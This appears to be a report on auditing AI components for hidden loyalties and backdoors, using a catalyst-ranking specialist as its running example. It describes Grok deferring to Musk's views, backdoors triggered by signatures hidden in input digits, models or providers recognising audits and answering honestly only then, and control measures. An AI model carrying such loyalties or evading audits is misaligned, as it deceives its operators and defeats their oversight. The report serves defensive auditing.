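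The behaviour varied. In another user's run of the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and replied "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok searched more widely and wrote a long comparison of both sides. These were single runs, so they suggest an explanation but can't confirm it.

The system prompt that Grok disclosed did not mention Musk. Willison guessed that Grok searched for Musk's views when asked for its own because it identified xAI as its builder and Musk as xAI's owner. Experts disagreed about the cause in *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*, an Associated Press report published by The Journal. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist, thought the model interpreted "you" as xAI's leadership. Tim Kellogg, a software architect, said the behaviour seemed "baked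 into the core of Grok".

xAI's statement of 15 July gave much the same explanation as Willison. It said that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but, knowing it was xAI's, searched for what the company or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". Two days earlier, xAI had said that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was working on a fix to the model, as The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reported. In the meantime it added a line to the system prompt telling Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

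This explanation is plausible and fits the effect of the change in wording. But a model deliberately trained to defer to Musk could have run the same searches, and the company would have had a motive to give the same explanation. Outsiders could not examine the training, and xAI had not published the technical report that usually accompanies a new model. Grok's displayed reasoning showed the searches, which is some evidence against deliberate concealment, but someone who installed a loyalty carelessly could also have left them visible.

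One-sided behaviour alone can't establish intent, so investigators need evidence from training data, internal messages or records of who changed the model. Access to these sources can also help them find a planted objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, three of four teams uncovered an objective that another team had secretly trained into a model. The audits included questioning the model and analysing its training data and internal workings.

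In November 2025, Grok claimed that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. VentureBeat's *Grok 4.1 Fast's compelling dev access and Agent Tools API overshadowed* (2025) reported that Grok was often far more critical when given the same prompts about Bill Gates. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". Leading questions could explain the extravagant praise, but they don't explain as well why Grok treated Musk and Gates differently. But users may have shared only the most striking examples. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* reported that xAI also appeared to be deleting the posts. Anyone investigating therefore needed their own copies.

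### Tracing and redoing the affected work

If the tilt persists after the swaps, the operator should suspend the specialist for the decisions the tilt affects. In the running example, a replica can take over the 50 monthly jobs that involve A's alloys. The specialist can keep the other 950 if new tests show no tilt in those jobs and mistakes in them are easy to reverse.

The operator then has to find out how far back the problem goes. The review should start from the last check the specialist passed that could have revealed this tilt, or from its first job if there was no such check. The component inventory and logs show which calculations, publications and training sets used the specialist's rankings.

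Banerjee and Aarne imagine a bad case in which a company learns that its coding agent has been inserting vulnerabilities for nine months. Its customers can't tell safe code from compromised code and have to rewrite years of work.

Good records greatly reduce the number of jobs the operator has to recheck. Over nine months, the catalyst specialist handled 9,000 jobs, of which 450 involved A's alloys. If the operator reruns those 450 with an honest replica, it should expect about 207 disagreements: 180 from tilted rankings and 27 from ordinary differences. It can then run the calculations on the disputed candidates in those 207 jobs. It should also check a sample of the other 8,550 jobs, in case it has identified the wrong principal or the loyalty is broader than it looks.

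The operator should redo work in order of consequence:

1. results that people are about to act on, such as the choice of material for a costly experiment
2. published conclusions and patent filings
3. rankings that the operator used to train other models
4. rejected candidates that could still change a current project
5. results that nobody has used.

Deleting tilted rankings from a training set does not repair a model that has already learned from them. The operator has to test that model with its own matched pairs and retrain it if it shows the same tilt. If the next training run is about to start, the operator should do the third item on the list first.

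The operator should give the supplier the dates, version records, size of the effect and some of the matched pairs, and describe the tilt without alleging a motive. It should keep the other pairs back, because the supplier might correct only the examples it has seen. As far as contracts allow, the operator should also give the same facts to other users of the component, who may have relied on it when making decisions. Banerjee points out that tracing a loyalty to the person who installed it can also stop that person from trying again elsewhere. Banerjee and Aarne propose a centre where AI developers and US security agencies would share information about threats, but a catalyst laboratory would probably have to contact other users itself.

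### When to act without knowing the cause

A tilt can misdirect research whether or not anyone intended it, so the operator doesn't have to prove a loyalty before protecting its decisions. It should act when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the tilt is real and unjustified by merit, H is the expected loss from leaving the component in place while the investigation continues, and C is the cost of the precaution. Suppose a tilt would waste $20,000 of experiments in a month, and sending the affected jobs to a replica costs $2,000. The precaution is then worthwhile if p is above 10%. In the earlier table, p is at most 40% after one alarm, since some of the honest tilts may reflect merit. Even if all of them did, p would be 10%, right at the threshold.

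Permanently replacing the specialist needs stronger evidence than suspending it, because replacement may cost more and the specialist may be right about A's alloys. So during the suspension, the operator should run calculations on the candidates that the specialist and the replica disagree about. If the calculations support the specialist, it can return to work. If they show an unjustified tilt and the supplier offers a corrected version, the operator should test that version on the pairs kept back earlier.

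## What cannot be established about a component that cannot be inspected

Most checks raise no alarm, and the operator then has to decide how strongly that suggests the component has no hidden loyalty. For an externally hosted specialist model that returns only text, more testing reduces the uncertainty due to sample size. Some uncertainty remains regardless of the number of tests, because a skilled attacker can build in a hidden loyalty that no feasible test will trigger.

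### What a clean sample shows

The simplest case is a fault that a script can recognise with certainty, such as a top-ranked catalyst that fails the user's stated criteria. Suppose the operator checks n representative jobs and finds no such fault. If the specialist committed it at a rate p, the probability of n clean jobs in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce such a run 5% of the time is

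p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the 3/n limit comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean jobs, the operator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.3%. At 1,000 jobs a month, a rate just under that limit would produce about three faulty outputs a month. If the sample had contained one faulty output, the limit would have been about 4.7/n, or 0.47%.

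A tilted ranking is harder to recognise than a broken criterion. If a check catches only 40% of tilted outputs, 1,000 clean jobs count as 400, and the upper limit on the rate of tilting rises to 0.75%. That limit is also for the average across all jobs, but a loyalty affects only some of them. About 50 of the 1,000 jobs involve the principal's alloys, and the rate on those jobs could still be nearly 6%.

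A loyalty that activates only under a rare condition can go undetected. If one in 100,000 real jobs meets the condition, a sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one. For a 95% chance, the operator would need about 300,000 jobs, or 25 years of the pipeline's work.

A condition that this laboratory would meet once in eight years could still matter, because 200 customers of the same size would together meet it about 24 times a year, which may be enough for the principal. Customers can improve their chance of catching it by pooling their results. If each of the 200 contributed 1,000 checked jobs, the combined sample would have an 86% chance of including the condition at least once, though someone would still have to recognise the tilt when it appeared.

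### Test jobs that differ from real ones

The 3/n limit holds only if the test jobs come from the same mix as the real ones. An operator may prefer to test on well-studied materials because it knows the right answers. Suppose the principal's alloys are new and appear in 1% of the test jobs but 5% of the real ones. Then 1,000 clean tests include only ten relevant jobs, and ten clean results are compatible with a tilt in 26% of such jobs. The overall rate in real work could be 1.3%, more than four times the 0.3% limit the operator would have reported. If the tests leave those alloys out, they set no limit on how the specialist treats them.

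The component may also behave differently because it, or its provider, recognises a test. A provider could send suspected tests to the genuine model. It could also substitute another model less often when the pattern of requests looks like an audit, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* points out.

An installer can get a similar effect without a filter. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a coding model that inserts flaws only when two triggers appear together. One is a sign that the code is American, and the other is a company's name or other text that the developer's own tests would not contain.

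If the specialist recognises 90% of the tests and answers those honestly, 1,000 tests count as 100, and the limit becomes 3% instead of 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, the tests set no limit. The operator doesn't know the percentage, so it cannot correct for this.

The best way to keep the specialist and its provider from knowing which jobs will be checked is to choose those jobs after the specialist has answered them. For example, the operator can draw 1,000 past jobs at random and check their rankings. The sample will also reflect the mix of jobs the specialist receives in normal use. However, this method doesn't work for matched pairs or known-answer jobs, because the operator has to send them as new requests. It also doesn't make rare conditions any more common in the sample.

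### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors stay hidden however cleverly the customer chooses its tests. They consider a firm that trains a classifier for a customer, such as a bank that wants to screen loan applications. A dishonest firm can use a training procedure that produces both a classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can get the answer they want from the classifier by changing any input very slightly, for example in the last digits of the loan amount.

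The backdoor is *undetectable* if every efficient test flags the backdoored classifier about as often as it flags an honestly trained one. In the terms used for other checks,

power − false-alarm rate ≈ 0

"Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A test with unlimited time could search for the key.

For black-box access, the result covers any classifier. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. The construction adds a small verifier alongside the classifier that treats part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. Ordinary inputs carry no valid signature, so the classifier answers normally. If the signature is valid, the verifier determines the output instead. A customer testing the classifier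 would have to forge a signature to find such an input.

This could work in a catalyst pipeline that takes crystal structures from a public database. A structure with 40 atoms has 120 coordinates. If the last two digits of each are too fine to have physical meaning, the principal has 240 digits to use, which is enough for a modern signature of about 150. The principal would upload its material with a signature in those digits, and the specialist would rank the material first.

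The operator could round the coordinates before sending them, which would destroy the signature. It could also rerun past jobs with the meaningless digits changed and see whether any ranking moved. The theorem does not rule out this second check, because the principal has already supplied the signed input. But Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that error-correcting codes can make the backdoor survive small changes, so an installer who expected rounding could prepare for it.

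The 2022 proofs cover much less when the inspector has full access to the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this is a stricter standard because anyone with the full description of a model can run every black-box test and also examine every weight. The signature backdoor is not designed to meet this standard, since its verifier is visible in the network.

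Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues meet the stricter standard for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, one with cosine units and one with ReLU units. The installer follows the prescribed training and tampers only with the random numbers that set the hidden layer's weights. The proofs assume that certain problems about lattices and about hidden patterns in random graphs are infeasible.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that in the cosine version, someone without the key can find inputs that mislead the classifier even more effectively than inputs made with the key, so the backdoor is undetectable but gives its owner no special power.

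### What carries over to language models

The full-access proofs depend on a hidden layer of random weights, but a language model learns its weights in training. They also depend on small numerical changes to the input, which have no direct equivalent in text.

The black-box result carries over more easily to a hosted service, because the provider can run the signature check as ordinary code in front of any model instead of building it into a neural network. But every backdoor of this kind activates only on an input that someone prepared with the key. A specialist that favours the principal's alloys whenever they appear needs no such input, so evidence of its loyalty accumulates in ordinary jobs. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that a broad loyalty is undetectable.

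Later work extends the full-access results, but under conditions that a language model in ordinary use doesn't meet. Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, assume that even honest developers scramble their networks with indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that hides how a program works. They call their constructions purely theoretical, and Bogdanov and colleagues consider this kind of obfuscation far from practical.

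Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoor resists detection even by a test with unlimited computing time. Whoever holds its key can find two very different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same. The backdoor works in deep networks, but only if the first layer has fixed random weights and the later layers neither stretch nor shrink the differences between inputs too much.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, claim to prove that backdoors can be undetectable in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12 over guessing. The proof compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean model to which the researchers added random noise. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that no real clean model looks like that copy. This matters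 because an operator expecting the supplier's original weights could treat the noise itself as a sign of tampering. Eggen and colleagues built a similar attack that doesn't rely on added noise, but only conjecture that it is undetectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a contrary result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples. To install one, the attacker needs a training procedure that can learn the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. So an attacker who uses only labels cannot install a rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for the defender to learn.

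Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together when the secret rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

This result is encouraging about poisoned data, but the defender needs the weights and a set of inputs already labelled as triggers or non-triggers. The customer of a hosted specialist has neither. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule behind a known backdoor, and doesn't show that anyone would have noticed the backdoor.

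### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An operator that can't detect a backdoor may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see. Their method needs only queries. It combines the component's answers to random related questions instead of relying on its direct answer to the question the operator wants answered.

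One example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the error rate falls towards zero as the number of repetitions grows.

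A simplified version for catalysts would work if a property varied linearly with composition. To check alloy A, the operator would query the component on a random alloy R and on the composition halfway between A and R. If R scores 6.0 and the midpoint scores 6.5, A should score about 7.0. A direct answer of 7.8 would look suspicious, and the operator could instead average the estimates from many choices of R.

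The proofs cover only problems whose true answers lie close to a few mathematical forms, such as linear functions and polynomials. Catalytic activity can rise and fall sharply with composition, so the method may be useful only over narrow ranges of composition. A simpler defence is to average the component's answers for inputs close to A. This fails if the installer also raised the scores of A's neighbours, which would happen if the specialist learned to favour a family of alloys.

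Other methods need access to the model's weights. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted a second, known backdoor in an already backdoored language model and then trained the model to ignore it. They aimed to remove the original backdoor as a side effect. Planting the second backdoor erased about 56% of the originals across 115 experiments. After the whole procedure, the original attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in 35 of the 40 runs they scored in detail. Traces of the trigger remained in the model's internal activity even when the model behaved normally.

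These backdoors made the model take a definite action, such as deleting a file, and nobody seems to have tried the procedure on a small bias in rankings. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) say in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* that methods that work without knowing the trigger vary in success across models and attacks. Their own method edits the weights directly but requires knowing the trigger first.

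### Whether black-box access is enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to query a model. The case is strong for narrow loyalties, because an auditor who can only send requests has to guess which ones would reveal the loyalty. An auditor with the weights can also compute which change to an input would most affect the answer, study the model's internal activity, or fine-tune the model and see whether hidden behavior appears. The undetectable signature backdoor is the extreme example, since no set of queries reveals it but someone reading the weights might notice the verifier. Lamerton and Roger's audits failed completely until the auditor knew the principal.

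An operator can still guard against hidden loyalties in a component it cannot inspect. If the component specializes in catalysts, the operator can list the parties with a reason to corrupt it, which narrows the search. Broad loyalties affect outputs often enough for matched-pair tests to reveal them. The operator can also check some outputs without trusting the component, for example by testing in a laboratory whether a recommended material works.

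The last reply is the strongest, but it applies only to the materials the specialist recommends, not those it discards. The other two do not help when the principal is missing from the list or the loyalty depends on a condition that rarely occurs. Black-box checks can therefore support a claim about broad favouritism towards named parties, but little else.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because such access provides evidence about the actual system and carries less risk for the supplier than handing over the weights. The paper also argues that the results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice, but they may not if the provider can recognise an audit.

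Even a model's weights seldom reveal a loyalty that came from training data, so an operator with some bargaining power should ask for both the weights and the training data. If it can get nothing else, it should ask for token probabilities. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that in March 2025 OpenAI and DeepSeek offered probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, while Anthropic and Mistral offered none. Providers can also withdraw such access, and several restricted a related feature after researchers used it to reconstruct a model's full set of probabilities.

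### Substitutes for inspection

If the supplier refuses to hand over the weights, it may still agree to one of five arrangements.

| Arrangement | What it proves | Cost and maturity in 2025–2026 | Whom the operator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor with confidential access | What the auditor's methods found in the files it saw | Labour-intensive, with methods still underdeveloped | The auditor, and the supplier to show the real files |
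| Escrowed weights | Nothing at first; preserves evidence for a later investigation | Cheap, and familiar from ordinary software | The escrow agent, and the supplier to deposit the right file |
| Attested hardware | Which program and model file ran | Available, with a modest slowdown, but the supplier has to adopt it | The chip maker, and the security of a machine in the supplier's hands |
| Cryptographic proof of inference | That a particular set of weights produced this answer | Substantial extra computation for large language models | Whoever vouches for those weights |
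| Supplier warranty | Nothing about the model; gives the operator a legal claim | Available now for the price of negotiating it | The supplier's knowledge, honesty and ability to pay |

An outside auditor comes closest to establishing whom the component serves, because it can read the training data, compare the weights with the original and question staff. The supplier can protect its secrets by having the auditor work on the supplier's machines and publish only the conclusions. The operator should also ask for a list of the methods used and the files examined, with the files' hashes. Without that list, the operator can't tell whether "no problem found" reflects a month of work or an afternoon. Banerjee and Aarne judge that model auditing as a whole remains significantly underdeveloped, so even a diligent auditor may miss a slight bias.

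In *escrow*, a neutral agent holds a copy of the weights and releases it to an investigator under agreed conditions, such as a repeated alarm. This prevents the supplier from replacing the evidence. To confirm that the copy is genuine, the agent can run it on jobs the operator has already sent to the live service and compare the answers. The deposit should include the training data and system prompts, because the weights alone may not explain a bias.

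*Attested hardware* contains a protected key that the chip maker installed. The chip computes a hash of the program and model it has loaded, then signs that hash together with a fresh random number from the customer, which stops the supplier from replaying an old signature. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes this as a promising way to prove which model is running, with less performance overhead than cryptographic proofs, but notes that it depends on specific infrastructure. The hash has to cover the system prompt and any code that routes requests, because either could contain a hidden loyalty. The protection also has to withstand prolonged physical tampering, because the supplier has the machine in its own building.

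A *cryptographic proof of inference* removes the need to trust the hardware. The supplier publishes a commitment to its weights, a short string that fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it sends a proof that the answer came from those weights. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that the overhead is substantial for large language models. A small specialist model that returns one number per material would need far less computation, so proofs could become practical for such models first. The operator could also ask for proofs on a random sample of jobs, if the supplier must commit to its answers before learning which jobs are in the sample.

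Both technologies solve the problem of partial substitution, but proving which model ran does not show whose interests it serves. If the supplier trained the specialist to favour its own alloys, every answer will still come with a valid proof. The proof becomes useful once an auditor has examined the weights with a particular hash, because the operator can then confirm that the audited model is the one answering.

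A proof of training would show how the model was produced. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues identify two problems with this option. First, their full-access backdoors enter through the random numbers used in training, so the customer would have to supply those numbers or check that they are truly random. Second, such proofs suit a customer who specifies the whole training procedure and only rents the computers. The buyer of a catalyst specialist is instead paying for the supplier's expertise, including its choice of data.

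A *warranty* is the easiest assurance to obtain. The supplier can declare its financial interests in the candidate materials, promise that it has not instructed the model to favour anyone, and agree to report changes and keep records. But many warranties cover only what the supplier knows, so a loyalty secretly planted by an employee would not break a promise made "to the best of our knowledge". An unconditional promise moves that risk to the supplier, though the operator would still have to prove the bias to make a claim.

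### Wording an assurance statement

Someone who reads that a laboratory "verified" its specialist may assume much more than the checks showed. A sound statement names the version, the access level, the parties tested and the smallest tilt that the test could reliably detect. For the running example, it might read:

> The laboratory tested version 4.2 of the supplier's catalyst specialist from July to September 2026. It saw only the returned text, not the weights, training data or system prompt. It ran 134 matched pairs for each of the 20 parties in the annex, and no average difference reached the alarm threshold. For each party, the test had about an 80% chance of detecting an average tilt of 0.5 points on a 10-point scale. The laboratory also drew 1,000 real jobs at random after the specialist had answered them, and the top-ranked material met the user's stated criteria every time. With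 95% confidence, the specialist breaks those criteria in fewer than 0.3% of similar jobs. These results do not exclude a hidden loyalty, and they do not cover other parties, smaller or rarer tilts, different kinds of job or later versions. This statement expires on 31 December 2026, or earlier if the supplier changes the specialist.

The 80% figure matters because a laboratory could truthfully say "we found no evidence of a hidden loyalty" about a component that nobody had tested. If the laboratory repeated some tests after an unwelcome result, the statement should include the earlier results too.

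Other kinds of evidence need similar care:

| Evidence | Wording it supports | Wording that goes too far |
|---|---|---|
| Valid hardware attestation | "The model with this hash produced these answers" | "The model is trustworthy" |
| Outside audit without findings | "The auditor examined these files with these methods and reported no favouritism towards the listed parties" | "Independently certified free of hidden loyalties" |
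| Supplier warranty | "The supplier states that it has no financial interest in the candidates" | "The component has no conflict of interest" |
| Agreement with a replica | "Two components from different suppliers usually chose the same candidates" | "A second model confirmed the ranking" |

### Decisions the component should not hold

Banerjee and Aarne describe AI control, an approach that focuses on catching and blocking harmful behaviour in use, since certainty about a system's integrity may never be possible. A laboratory can apply it by limiting what an uninspected component is allowed to decide.

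Suppose the specialist's ranking will determine which material goes into a $5 million pilot plant, and a wrong choice would waste the whole sum. Even a 0.3% chance of a tilted choice would mean an expected loss of $15,000, which would pay for a good deal of independent checking. But the 0.3% came from routine jobs, and a pilot-plant decision may be the first of its kind. An installer who wanted one large contract would choose an activation condition that only such a decision meets, so a clean record on routine jobs would provide no evidence about whether the ranking for the plant is tilted.

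For a choice like this, the specialist can suggest candidates, but the choice should be based on measurements or calculations that don't depend on the specialist. Someone else should add a few candidates, in case the specialist's list leaves out the strongest rival.

The same applies when nothing later would reveal a mistake. A specialist can rank 20 candidates, but it should not permanently delete the bottom 16, because the operator needs them for its near-miss tests.

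A component also should not judge a matter in which its supplier has a known stake. If the supplier sells one of the alloys, the operator can send those jobs elsewhere without proving that the component is loyal to the supplier, just as a journal would not ask an author to review their own paper. For the same reason, the specialist should not decide whether its replacement is good enough.

If the laboratory can't find an independent measurement, a second supplier or a qualified person to check an irreversible decision, it should postpone the decision or choose a smaller step that it can undo. In the pilot-plant case, it could make a few grams of the three leading materials and measure them before ordering any equipment.
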